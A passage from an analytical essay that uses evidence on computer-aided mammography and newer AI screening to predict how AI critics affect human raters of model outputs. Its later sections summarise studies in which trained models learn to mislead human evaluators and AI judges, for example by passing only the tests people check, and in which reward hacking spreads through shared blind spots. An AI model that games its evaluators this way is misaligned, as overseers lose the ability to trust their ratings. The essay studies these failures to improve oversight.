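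Radiologists have less chance to learn how good their software is, since they may wait a year or more to find out that they missed a cancer. They also can't accept all of its marks, because it marks the mammograms of most healthy women. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* concludes that considering an aid's advice is worthwhile only for users who can tell when the advice is likely to be wrong. Other users would do better to routinely accept it or to ignore it.

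### The burden of false marks

The most a radiologist can gain from CAD is also small in absolute terms. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic estimate in the literature, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. Radiologists who find 4 to 5 cancers per 1,000 women would find 5 to 6 with CAD. To find that one extra cancer, they would have to examine and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

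A radiologist who reads fifty mammograms in a session would therefore see one useful mark in twenty sessions and 100 to 200 false marks in each session. Even radiologists who dismissed 99.9% of the false marks would still act on two to four of them for every extra cancer found. If they dismissed 97.4%, the rate in the study mentioned earlier, they would act on 50 to 100.

Other warning systems have this problem too. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that when a danger is rare, most warnings are false, even if the detector is very sensitive and its threshold is strict. As a result, people often respond slowly or not at all. In mammography, a reader who has dismissed thousands of marks may also dismiss the one on a cancer, so the software would help less with the cancers it marks.

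Manufacturers could raise the threshold to reduce false marks, but the best setting depends on the reader as well as the software. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the best threshold for an automated monitor alone is not the best for the monitor and a person together. A manufacturer who tunes CAD only by counting correct and false marks may therefore choose the wrong setting.

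### Turning the software's output into a probability

To weigh a mark correctly, a radiologist needs at least a rough idea of how likely cancer is given the software's result. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch et al., 2022) tested this with 28 radiologists, three of them mammography specialists. The radiologists saw no mammograms. For each imaginary case, they were told how common cancer was (0.5% or 5%), what share of cancers the software caught (95% or 100%), how often it raised a false alarm (5% to 95%), and whether it had called the case positive or negative. They then estimated the probability of cancer.

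The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is often surprisingly low. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and that the software flags 95% of women with cancer and 5% of women without it. Among 100,000 women, it will flag 475 with cancer and 4,975 without, so only 8.7% of the women it flags will have cancer. If it flags 50% of women without cancer, that share falls to just under 1%.

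On average, the radiologists overestimated the probability of cancer by 30 percentage points. They gave too little weight to how rare cancer was, and took the false-alarm rate into account only when the result was positive. Their estimates were too high even when software that caught every cancer had marked the case negative, which made the probability zero. In a second experiment, 25 people without medical training made similar errors. They chose to recall 83% of the women with a positive result and 38% of those with a negative one.

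Part of this overestimation may come from the study's design. When the correct answer is close to zero, nearly every mistake, including a careless guess, is an overestimate. The task also differed from reading a mammogram, where radiologists judge the image themselves and never have to state a probability. American radiologists recall only about 10% of women, so they clearly don't act on estimates like these.

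The errors also do not explain why readers miss unmarked cancers, because someone who overestimates the chance of cancer after a negative result trusts that result too little and should be more likely to recall the woman. Such errors would help to explain the extra recalls of healthy women in Fenton's studies more than any loss of sensitivity.

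## Do newer AI systems for mammography give a different result?

Newer AI systems have done better than CAD in actual screening. A Swedish randomized trial and a German study of more than 460,000 women both found more cancers with AI than without it, with no significant rise in recalls. These systems use deep learning and are trained on large collections of mammograms with known outcomes. They also do more than mark suspicious places. In Sweden, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. In Germany, the software alerted radiologists when they had just judged a mammogram normal that it had rated suspicious.

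Because of these extra functions, a higher detection rate is not evidence that readers search unmarked areas well. If the AI directs more attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, screening can find more cancers overall even if readers look less carefully at the rest.

### A randomized trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is normal practice there. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms with a score of 10 had two readers and nearly all the others had one.

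Radiologists saw the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious places on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists were told to read the case first and switch on the marks at the end. They therefore used the score concurrently and the marks as a second reader. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously false.

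The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. The table's screening results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Its interval cancer results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, except for the raw counts, which come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

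| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
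| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer with AI |

In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures give a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it, which means that screening with AI was better at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women. In Fenton's first CAD study, by contrast, the radiologists had only become more willing to recall women.

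The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Telegraph India reports that AI reduced them by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The trial met its aim of showing that AI does not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI reduces them.

The gain in sensitivity was also probably smaller than it looks. Women were randomly assigned to the two groups, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group, at screening or in the following two years, and only 355 in the control group. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have become interval cancers, the AI group would have had about 17 interval cancers instead of 82. Most of the 76 were therefore probably cancers that radiologists would have found at a later screen, or that nobody would ever have diagnosed.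 Finding a cancer one round earlier may well help the woman, and is the benefit Nishikawa thought users of CAD could expect. But it raises measured sensitivity without much reducing the number of cancers missed.

The kinds of cancer detected with AI are more encouraging than those detected with CAD. Fenton's first study found more DCIS with CAD but no increase in invasive cancer. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, most of them small, and there was no increase in the lowest grade of DCIS.

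An earlier report on the first 80,000 women had found 20% more cancers with AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the gain grew to 29% because radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it. The increase could also be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely. If trust did grow, radiologists may also have looked less carefully at mammograms with low scores.

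### A German study with a "safety net"

The German study, PRAIM, did not assign women to groups at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram. For each case, each radiologist could choose either ordinary viewing software or a viewer with AI from the Berlin company Vara, which also contributed to the study. A case counted as part of the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer.

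The AI tagged 57% of cases as "normal" in the radiologist's list. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it used a "safety net". The radiologist first read the case without help, and if she judged it unsuspicious, an alert showed her the suspicious area. She could then change or keep her decision. The remaining cases had no tag or alert.

| | With AI (260,739 women) | Without AI (201,079 women) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
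|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) |

Without the adjustment, AI's advantage in detection is less than half as large and the recall rate is clearly higher with AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust because some radiologists read the cases tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to the other software for the rest, which made cases with cancer more likely to end up in the control group. They corrected for this by giving the most weight to cases that could easily have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and whether they had the tag. They also tested the method on a comparison where AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of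 only 0.8%. The adjusted result is believable, but it is weaker evidence than a result from a randomized trial.

More than half of the gain was in DCIS, where detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. This resembles the pattern with CAD more than the Swedish result does. The paper has no data on interval cancers, which require two to three years of follow-up, so we can't yet tell how many of the additional cancers would have caused harm before the next screen.

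Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their decision after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the 204 would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong. As in sequential CAD studies, radiologists who expect an alert may also rush the first reading, which would inflate the count. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this weakness, because it counts every cancer found at screening.

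The study did not measure how much reading the AI could save, because two radiologists still read every case.

### Other evaluations

In some workflows, radiologists don't see the AI's output until they have made their decisions. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, the software read each mammogram separately from two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high score sent a case to joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. The AI could not have drawn anyone's eyes away from an unmarked cancer, because nobody saw its output during the reading.

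The gain was much smaller than in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues think one reason may be that the radiologists in MASAI had the AI's information while they read, though the two studies also used different software. If they are right, showing radiologists the AI's output helps overall, even if it makes them search low-scored cases less carefully.

Another nonrandomized study, cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found 17% more cancers, 34% less reading and 32% fewer false positives with AI.

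*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, evaluated Google's system in the British health service. Researchers ran the software on 115,973 old mammograms and followed the women's records for 39 months. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are low, probably because the long follow-up includes many cancers that were not yet visible on the mammograms.

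The software also identified 25% of the interval cancers, so its errors only partly overlapped with the readers' errors and it could add to their accuracy. But no radiologist acted on its output. The researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the software and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7%. They also ran the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where they had to reset its threshold because the data differed too much from the old mammograms.

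A larger British trial started in November 2026 and has no results yet. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Cancers with a low AI score

To find out whether readers neglect what the AI passes over, we would need to know what share of the cancers with low AI scores they catch. The published figures come close but don't give that share. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the results for the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group, in a table that leaves out 306 women whose mammograms had no score.

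| AI score | Women screened | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (two readers, marks available) | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 72.3 |
| 8 or 9 (one reader, marks available) | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 1 to 7 (one reader, no marks) | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |

Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women whose mammograms carried no marks. They may not have found all six by searching the mammograms carefully, since they also recalled some women because they had reported a lump or another symptom. When Lång and colleagues wrote, the two years of follow-up had not ended, so the number of cancers radiologists missed in this group was still unknown. It may well be larger than six. In earlier studies of the same version of the software, 55% of interval cancers came from mammograms with scores below 10, though many of those cancers may not have been visible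 at the time.

The German study at least has a comparison group, because the software also processed the control group's mammograms. Among cases tagged "normal", radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. We would expect such a shortfall if the tag made radiologists less careful.

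But there are good reasons to doubt that explanation. The gap could be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total. The counts are also unadjusted, and radiologists chose which viewer to use, sometimes after seeing the tag. A radiologist who noticed a suspicious spot on a case tagged "normal" may have switched to the other viewer, which had better tools for examining it, and the cancer would then have counted in the control group. The recall rates don't fit the explanation well either. If the tag had simply reassured radiologists, they should have recalled fewer of the women whose cases were tagged, but they recalled slightly more (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8 in the control group).

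Radiologists in the AI group spent less time on these cases, with a median reading time of 16 seconds for cases tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for cases with no tag or alert. Some of this difference is expected, since an obviously healthy mammogram takes less time to read. The researchers could not time the control group, so we don't know how long the same cases take without the tag.

The overall results would hardly change if readers missed every cancer with a low score. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the cases tagged "normal", the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual results. In the first part of MASAI, leaving out the six cancers with scores of 1 to 7 would have reduced the AI group's total from 244 to 238, still well above the control group's 203. A large gain in cancers found at screening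 therefore doesn't show whether readers examined low-scored mammograms carefully, or at all.

The designers of MASAI wanted radiologists to treat these mammograms differently. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists become stricter about recalling healthy women when the score is low and less likely to miss a cancer when it is high. An ideal user would also adjust this way, but only after looking at the whole image. Radiologists found only about one cancer per 5,000 low-scored mammograms, and Kunar's untrained participants seemed to give up too soon even at a rate of one in 190. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* was motivated by a similar concern, that sorting mammograms by risk may shift radiologists' criterion without their knowing.

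In MASAI, AI may have made radiologists less likely to find invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. They found 31 with AI and 40 without it, although they found more cancers overall with AI. The difference in lobular cancers is not statistically significant (ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.23). Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software tends to give these cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support this.

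MASAI is also harder to interpret because most low-scored mammograms had one reader instead of two. If radiologists missed more cancers in those mammograms, the lack of a second reader might be the cause. When the final results came out, Lång told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team was running the same software on the control group's mammograms to compare how readers did on low-risk and high-risk cases. That would be the most direct test so far in ordinary screening.

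### When the AI is wrong

Experiments show that radiologists still follow incorrect output from newer systems. In the best-known mammography experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion while viewing a category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggested category was correct for the 10 practice cases but wrong for 12 of the 40 cases that followed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the radiologists chose the right category.

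| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups were affected less, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Five radiology societies cite this experiment in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* as a reason to question the assumption that a person and an AI will catch each other's errors.

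The drop somewhat overstates the harm. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every case, so we don't know how often they would have chosen the wrong category without one. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. As in Alberdi's 2004 experiment, the aid became much less reliable after the readers had learned to trust it. Commercial software is usually wrong in fewer than 30% of cases, at least among ordinary screening mammograms.

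The experiment also concerns judgement more than search. The suggested category is a conclusion about the whole case, so it is closer to MASAI's risk score or PRAIM's "normal" tag than to CAD marks, where a missing mark only leaves a spot unflagged. The experiment suggests that a radiologist who sees a suspicious spot on a low-scored mammogram may dismiss it because of the score.

In a 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiologists in training gave their reasons for revising assessments after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, some said the output had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. These explanations may be unreliable,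 because people are often poor at explaining why they changed their minds.

Research on other images shows a clearer effect of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The very experienced readers' results did not change. Each percentage comes from 30 readings. The experiment measured the response to false marks, and a reader who resists those may still be reassured when there is no mark.

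### Why the results differ from those for CAD

One reason is that the newer software is far more selective than CAD, which put about two marks on every case. In the first part of MASAI, only 23% of mammograms scored high enough to carry any marks. The 7% with the top score included 85% of the cancers found, and radiologists found a cancer in about one of every 14 of these mammograms. They still had to reject many false alarms. In the whole trial, they recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of scores.

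Radiologists also used the software differently. In Fenton's and Lehman's studies, the software helped only by marking images, and the marks' value depended on whether the radiologist was willing to look again. In MASAI the AI also sent the riskiest cases to a second radiologist, and in PRAIM it interrupted radiologists who were about to call such cases normal. Nobody has separated the effect of better software from that of these workflows in either study, so we can't say how much Transpara's marks alone would help an American radiologist reading alone. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* also notes that MASAI was limited to one national programme, one type of machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

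The finding of "no net gain" therefore applies to the CAD software of its time, as American radiologists used it, and is a poor basis for predicting the overall effect of a better aid. However, Taplin's radiologists caught fewer of the cancers the software did not mark when they used CAD than when they didn't, even though their overall sensitivity hardly changed. A similar loss could still exist alongside MASAI's 29% gain.

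## What does mammography predict for people who review with an AI critic?

If raters respond to an AI critic as people responded to CAD, six predictions should hold. Researchers could test them by giving the same flawed outputs to raters with and without a critique, and counting how many flaws the raters catch, with separate counts for flaws the critic flagged and flaws it missed.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
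|---|---|
| Raters with a critic find more flaws in total but fewer of the unflagged ones | They find as many unflagged flaws as without the critic, or no more flaws in total |
| On a flawed output, a critique that reports nothing does more harm than one that comments only on the wrong places | Misplaced comments cause an equal or larger loss |
| The strongest raters lose most on unflagged flaws | Raters who do best without the critic lose no more than the others |
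| Raters miss more unflagged flaws even when they spend as long on each output | Only raters who work faster with the critic miss more |
| Average accuracy hides the loss | Where the average holds steady or rises, so does detection of unflagged flaws |
| The loss grows when flaws are rare | The loss is the same whether few or many outputs are flawed |

### Support for each prediction

The best-supported prediction is that reviewers will catch fewer of the flaws that the critic doesn't flag. Taplin's radiologists and Drew's observers both caught fewer unmarked targets with the aid than without it. It is less certain that reviewers will catch more flaws in total, since only Drew's observers found more targets overall. But Taplin's radiologists had little to gain, because without CAD they already caught 83% of the visible lesions that the software marked. Raters have much more to gain if, without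 a critic, they miss most of the flaws it would flag.

The prediction about averages follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose a critic flags 90% of flaws and raters' detection of the other 10% falls by 25 percentage points. That loss lowers overall detection by only 2.5 points. A gain of three points on the flagged flaws would more than offset it, so the average would hide the loss, much as the averages did in the British trial and in Taplin's experiment.

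It is much less clear that a critique does the most harm when it reports nothing. Alberdi's 2004 experiment suggests this, but it had only five visible cancers on images with no mark. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found the opposite when participants searched for varied masses, and reviewing an output that could have many kinds of flaw resembles that task. Some critics also always report something, so the main danger with them is misplaced comments. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, describe an earlier OpenAI critic that they made produce critiques even of perfect summaries.

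The effect of rarity also depended on the task. It was large only when Kunar's participants were looking for one known cancer, so we might expect a larger loss among raters who check outputs for a single rare fault, such as a security hole, than among raters who look for anything wrong. Flaws of some kind are common. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters without a critic found something to criticize in 54% of the model's summaries. Serious flaws are rarer, and presumably become more so as models improve.

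The prediction that strong raters lose more with a critic rests on about 13 decisions by the six most skilled readers in the British trial, who did worse with CAD on the difficult cancers. In experiments with newer AI systems, by contrast, wrong output misled inexperienced readers most. There is still reason to expect strong raters to lose more, because they would have found more flaws on their own. If a critic halves everyone's detection of the flaws it doesn't flag, a rater who would have found 60% of them loses 30 percentage points, while one who would have found 10% loses five. To test this fairly, researchers would have to measure skill in a separate session without the critic, so that luck in the unaided session used for comparison does not distort the result.

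Reading time is a poor measure of how carefully people search. Neither Drew's observers nor the radiologists in AuntMinnieEurope's report on colon scans saved time with the aid. Raters who use a critic may spend as long on an output as before but search less of it, because they also need time to check the critic's comments. A company that monitors only how long its raters take would not notice that they were searching less.

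### How reviewing resembles reading mammograms

Radiologists and people who review with an AI critic both search for something easy to overlook, using an aid that is sometimes wrong, and both often search incompletely even without the aid. McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors caught so few planted bugs on their own mainly because they wrote short reviews with few comments. Missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, was the second reason, and the difficulty of the bugs was the third. A critic that discourages further searching would therefore worsen an existing weakness.

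Raters get even less feedback than radiologists, since they may never learn of a missed flaw. They are also unlikely to discover such mistakes by looking back at their own verdicts. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people compared unfamiliar texts and failed to notice 91% of the times the researcher secretly swapped their stated preference. Without feedback, raters cannot learn how often the critic misses something, so they have no good basis for deciding how much to trust it when it flags nothing.

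### How it differs

Unlike a CAD mark, a critic's comment contains a claim that the rater can check against a passage. Saunders and colleagues assume that it is easier to verify a reported bug than to find one. If so, raters should be better at telling useful comments from false ones than radiologists are with CAD marks, and the critic should help them more with the flaws it flags. But the critic doesn't explain what it leaves out, and a rater who has just confirmed three good comments may trust it more about the rest of the output.

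People usually read a text in order, whereas radiologists scan an image. Drew's observers never looked at many of the targets they missed. A rater who reads an answer from start to finish sees every line, so this kind of miss should be less common. The rater may still read a line without checking it, and some flaws are not in any one line. For instance, a summary can leave out an important fact, and the rater will find the omission only by reading the source. Saunders and colleagues told their raters to read only as much of the source as they needed. Bugs in real programs can also span many lines, which McAleese and colleagues did not investigate.

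Another difference is that one output can contain many flaws of different kinds. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of a harmless marked spot, doctors may still find the unmarked cancer during further tests and save her. Raters have no such follow-up, so if the critic objects to a confusing variable name and the rater lowers the score slightly, a security hole elsewhere in the program still passes. Because the critic's comment gives the rater a first finding, satisfaction of search could matter more here than it did with CAD. The experiment by Saunders and colleagues adds to this concern, because raters with the critic reported more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones.

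The best argument for using critics despite all this is that a critic may be far better than the rater at finding flaws. Suppose that a rater with a critic catches 97% of the flagged flaws, as Drew's observers did with marked targets, and none of the unflagged ones. A rater who would have caught 81% of all flaws alone catches more with the critic if it flags at least 84% of them. For a rater who would have caught 30% alone, the critic needs to flag only 31%. Since CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, many raters may be closer to the second case. Mammography was different, because radiologists already caught most of the cancers that CAD marked. For a single round of review, a good critic could be worth having even if raters stopped searching for themselves. The argument is weaker when the same reviews also train the model.

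### When the model learns from the verdicts

A model trained on raters' verdicts changes in response to what raters catch, so a flaw they regularly miss can become more common. In this respect, a flaw the AI critic fails to flag is more serious than a cancer the detection software fails to mark, because tumours do not adapt to the software.

Suppose Drew's rates apply to raters looking for 100 flaws, of which the critic flags 75. Without the critic, the raters would catch 81% of the flaws, whether or not the critic would have flagged them. With it, they would catch 97% of the flagged flaws and 56% of the unflagged ones.

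| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 75 flaws the critic flags | 14.25 | 2.25 |
| Missed, of the 25 it does not flag | 4.75 | 11 |
| All missed flaws | 19 | 13.25 |
| Unflagged share of missed flaws | 25% | 83% |

Raters miss fewer flaws overall, but most of the flaws they do miss are now the kind the critic misses. These numbers are only illustrative because they come from people searching for letters, and nobody knows whether the effect is as large for raters.

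In the example, raters are about fifteen times as likely to miss an unflagged flaw as a flagged one (44% against 3%). Training on their verdicts therefore penalizes flagged flaws almost every time and unflagged ones only about half the time. The result could still be good if the model stops making most of the flagged flaws without making more unflagged ones, because raters would then miss about 11 flaws instead of 19. The result will be bad if the model replaces so many flagged flaws with unflagged ones that the critic flags less than about 61% of all its flaws, the break-even point for Drew's rates.

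Training does not always favour a flaw that raters overlook. If the rater approves both a flawed answer and a sound one, neither gets an advantage. Training favours the flawed answer when it looks better, for example because it sounds certain where an honest answer would express uncertainty, or when the model cannot produce a sound one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of adaptation with human evaluators and no critic. In a pilot study, people who judged programs relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, people approved 14 percentage points more of the model's programs, though hardly any more were correct. They also accepted 18 points more of the wrong programs, which contained fewer of the errors that people usually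 check for. In a separate task with questions about long passages, one form of training raised acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 65%. Evaluators had only three minutes per question and ten per program, and might have caught more errors with more time.

A critic should catch some of these flaws, which is why OpenAI built one. But McAleese and colleagues did not test the effect of training a model on ratings that people made with a critic's help. They considered that test too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs leads to better models. They also warned that critics might introduce new consistent biases into the ratings, which could make training worse.

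### Models that learn to get past AI judges

More recent evidence comes from training in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. It shows how the judge's consistent mistakes affect the model being trained, though a person who checks the judge's comments might prevent some of these effects.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Acceptance did not rise in this way when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so training on the model's verdicts caused the rise. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right 76% to 88% of the time before this training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only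 about 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that makes few mistakes has few wrong answers to get accepted.

A better judge also helps. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against several fixed judges. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any pairing. The best judge accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at the start of training and about half by the end, when the other judges accepted 76% or more. One of the wrong answers it accepted was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

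These results complicate the argument that raters can rely on a critic that is much better than they are. Training can make even a good evaluator less reliable, because the model increasingly produces the errors that the evaluator misses. A critic's detection rate measured before training may therefore overstate how many errors it catches afterwards. A small amount of independent checking may help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward kept rising while its accuracy collapsed, but giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

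### Which errors spread

Training makes a flaw common only if the model carries it over from the outputs that raters judged to new ones. To examine when this happens, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

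One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the other questions about such capitals that it had answered correctly before, although it still answered questions about present-day capitals. It had not forgotten the answers, because it gave the right capital 94% of the time when it was prevented from saying "I don't know". In another test, changing only the twelve verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

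When the judge made the opposite mistake and accepted a wrong answer, the model usually learned that answer for that one question and did not make similar mistakes elsewhere. This weakens the worry about unflagged flaws, since an output with an unflagged flaw that the rater misses is also wrongly accepted. But preferences about the form of an answer did spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A critic's scattered oversights may therefore do little lasting damage, but if the critic regularly fails to flag a recognizable kind of flaw, such as missing error handling, the model could learn it as a habit.

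The same experiments suggest that false comments could do harm. In mammography, a false mark could lead to an unnecessary recall, but it had no effect on later tumours. If a critic repeatedly objects to a correct way of writing code and raters accept the objection, the model may learn not to write code that way. Yue and Vance studied only short answers from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to longer outputs.

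Such losses are hard to notice in overall figures. Models trained with strict judges and models trained with equally strict random rejections refused about the same number of questions they could have answered, but with strict judges the refusals were concentrated in certain categories. Wu found a similar problem in reward models. Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the training labels to halve the reward signal, yet the standard test, which measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, barely registered the change. Here the prediction that averages hide the loss applies to the models that raters help to train as well as to the raters themselves.

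### Blind spots that author and critic share

CAD and radiologists sometimes missed the same cancers because those cancers were faint. Shared misses can have another cause with an AI critic, which may be built from the same model that wrote the output. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticize them. They expected the critic to recognize any mistake the writer could recognize, but there is no reason to expect it to recognize others. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT and the ChatGPT versions used in their research also started from the same checkpoint, although CriticGPT then had its own training.

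A critic can still be useful despite a shared origin, because recognizing an error is often easier than avoiding it. But even when a model can tell that an answer is flawed, it may fail to explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that this gap closed in larger models. So a critic that reports nothing may have missed a flaw, or detected one and been unable to describe it.

Using a critic from another company helps less than we might hope. If two critics each miss a quarter of flaws and their errors are independent, only about 6% will get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, will both be right or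 both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. After correcting for this, the paper found that more capable models made more similar errors.

They also found that AI judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

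Combining several judges has not solved the problem. Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all approved it, but they still approved 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges caused models to refuse to name 85% to 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found that safety judges also shared a blind spot, and recommends audits that do not depend on such judges.

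Shared blind spots also make it harder to calculate how good a critic must be. Researchers often measure critics on flaws that people planted, which may not be the flaws a model would make or overlook. McAleese and colleagues made their planted bugs harder by asking contractors to choose ones that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Even so, the critic may flag a smaller share of the author's natural errors than of planted ones, and the natural errors are the ones that training can reinforce.

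## What have experiments with AI critics found?

Raters who work with an AI critic usually report more flaws than raters who work alone, as the mammography evidence suggests they would. But the main experiments' results are not broken down by whether the critic flagged the flaw, so we have only indirect evidence, which is mixed, on whether raters with a critic miss more of the unflagged flaws than raters working alone.

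### Do raters find more flaws?

In the early experiment by Saunders and colleagues, contractors read summaries of long passages and wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, deliberately adding a hard-to-spot flaw to some of theirs. For each summary, one contractor worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

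Contractors who used the critic wrote about 50% more criticisms than those working alone. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54%, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the model's critiques were about missing information.

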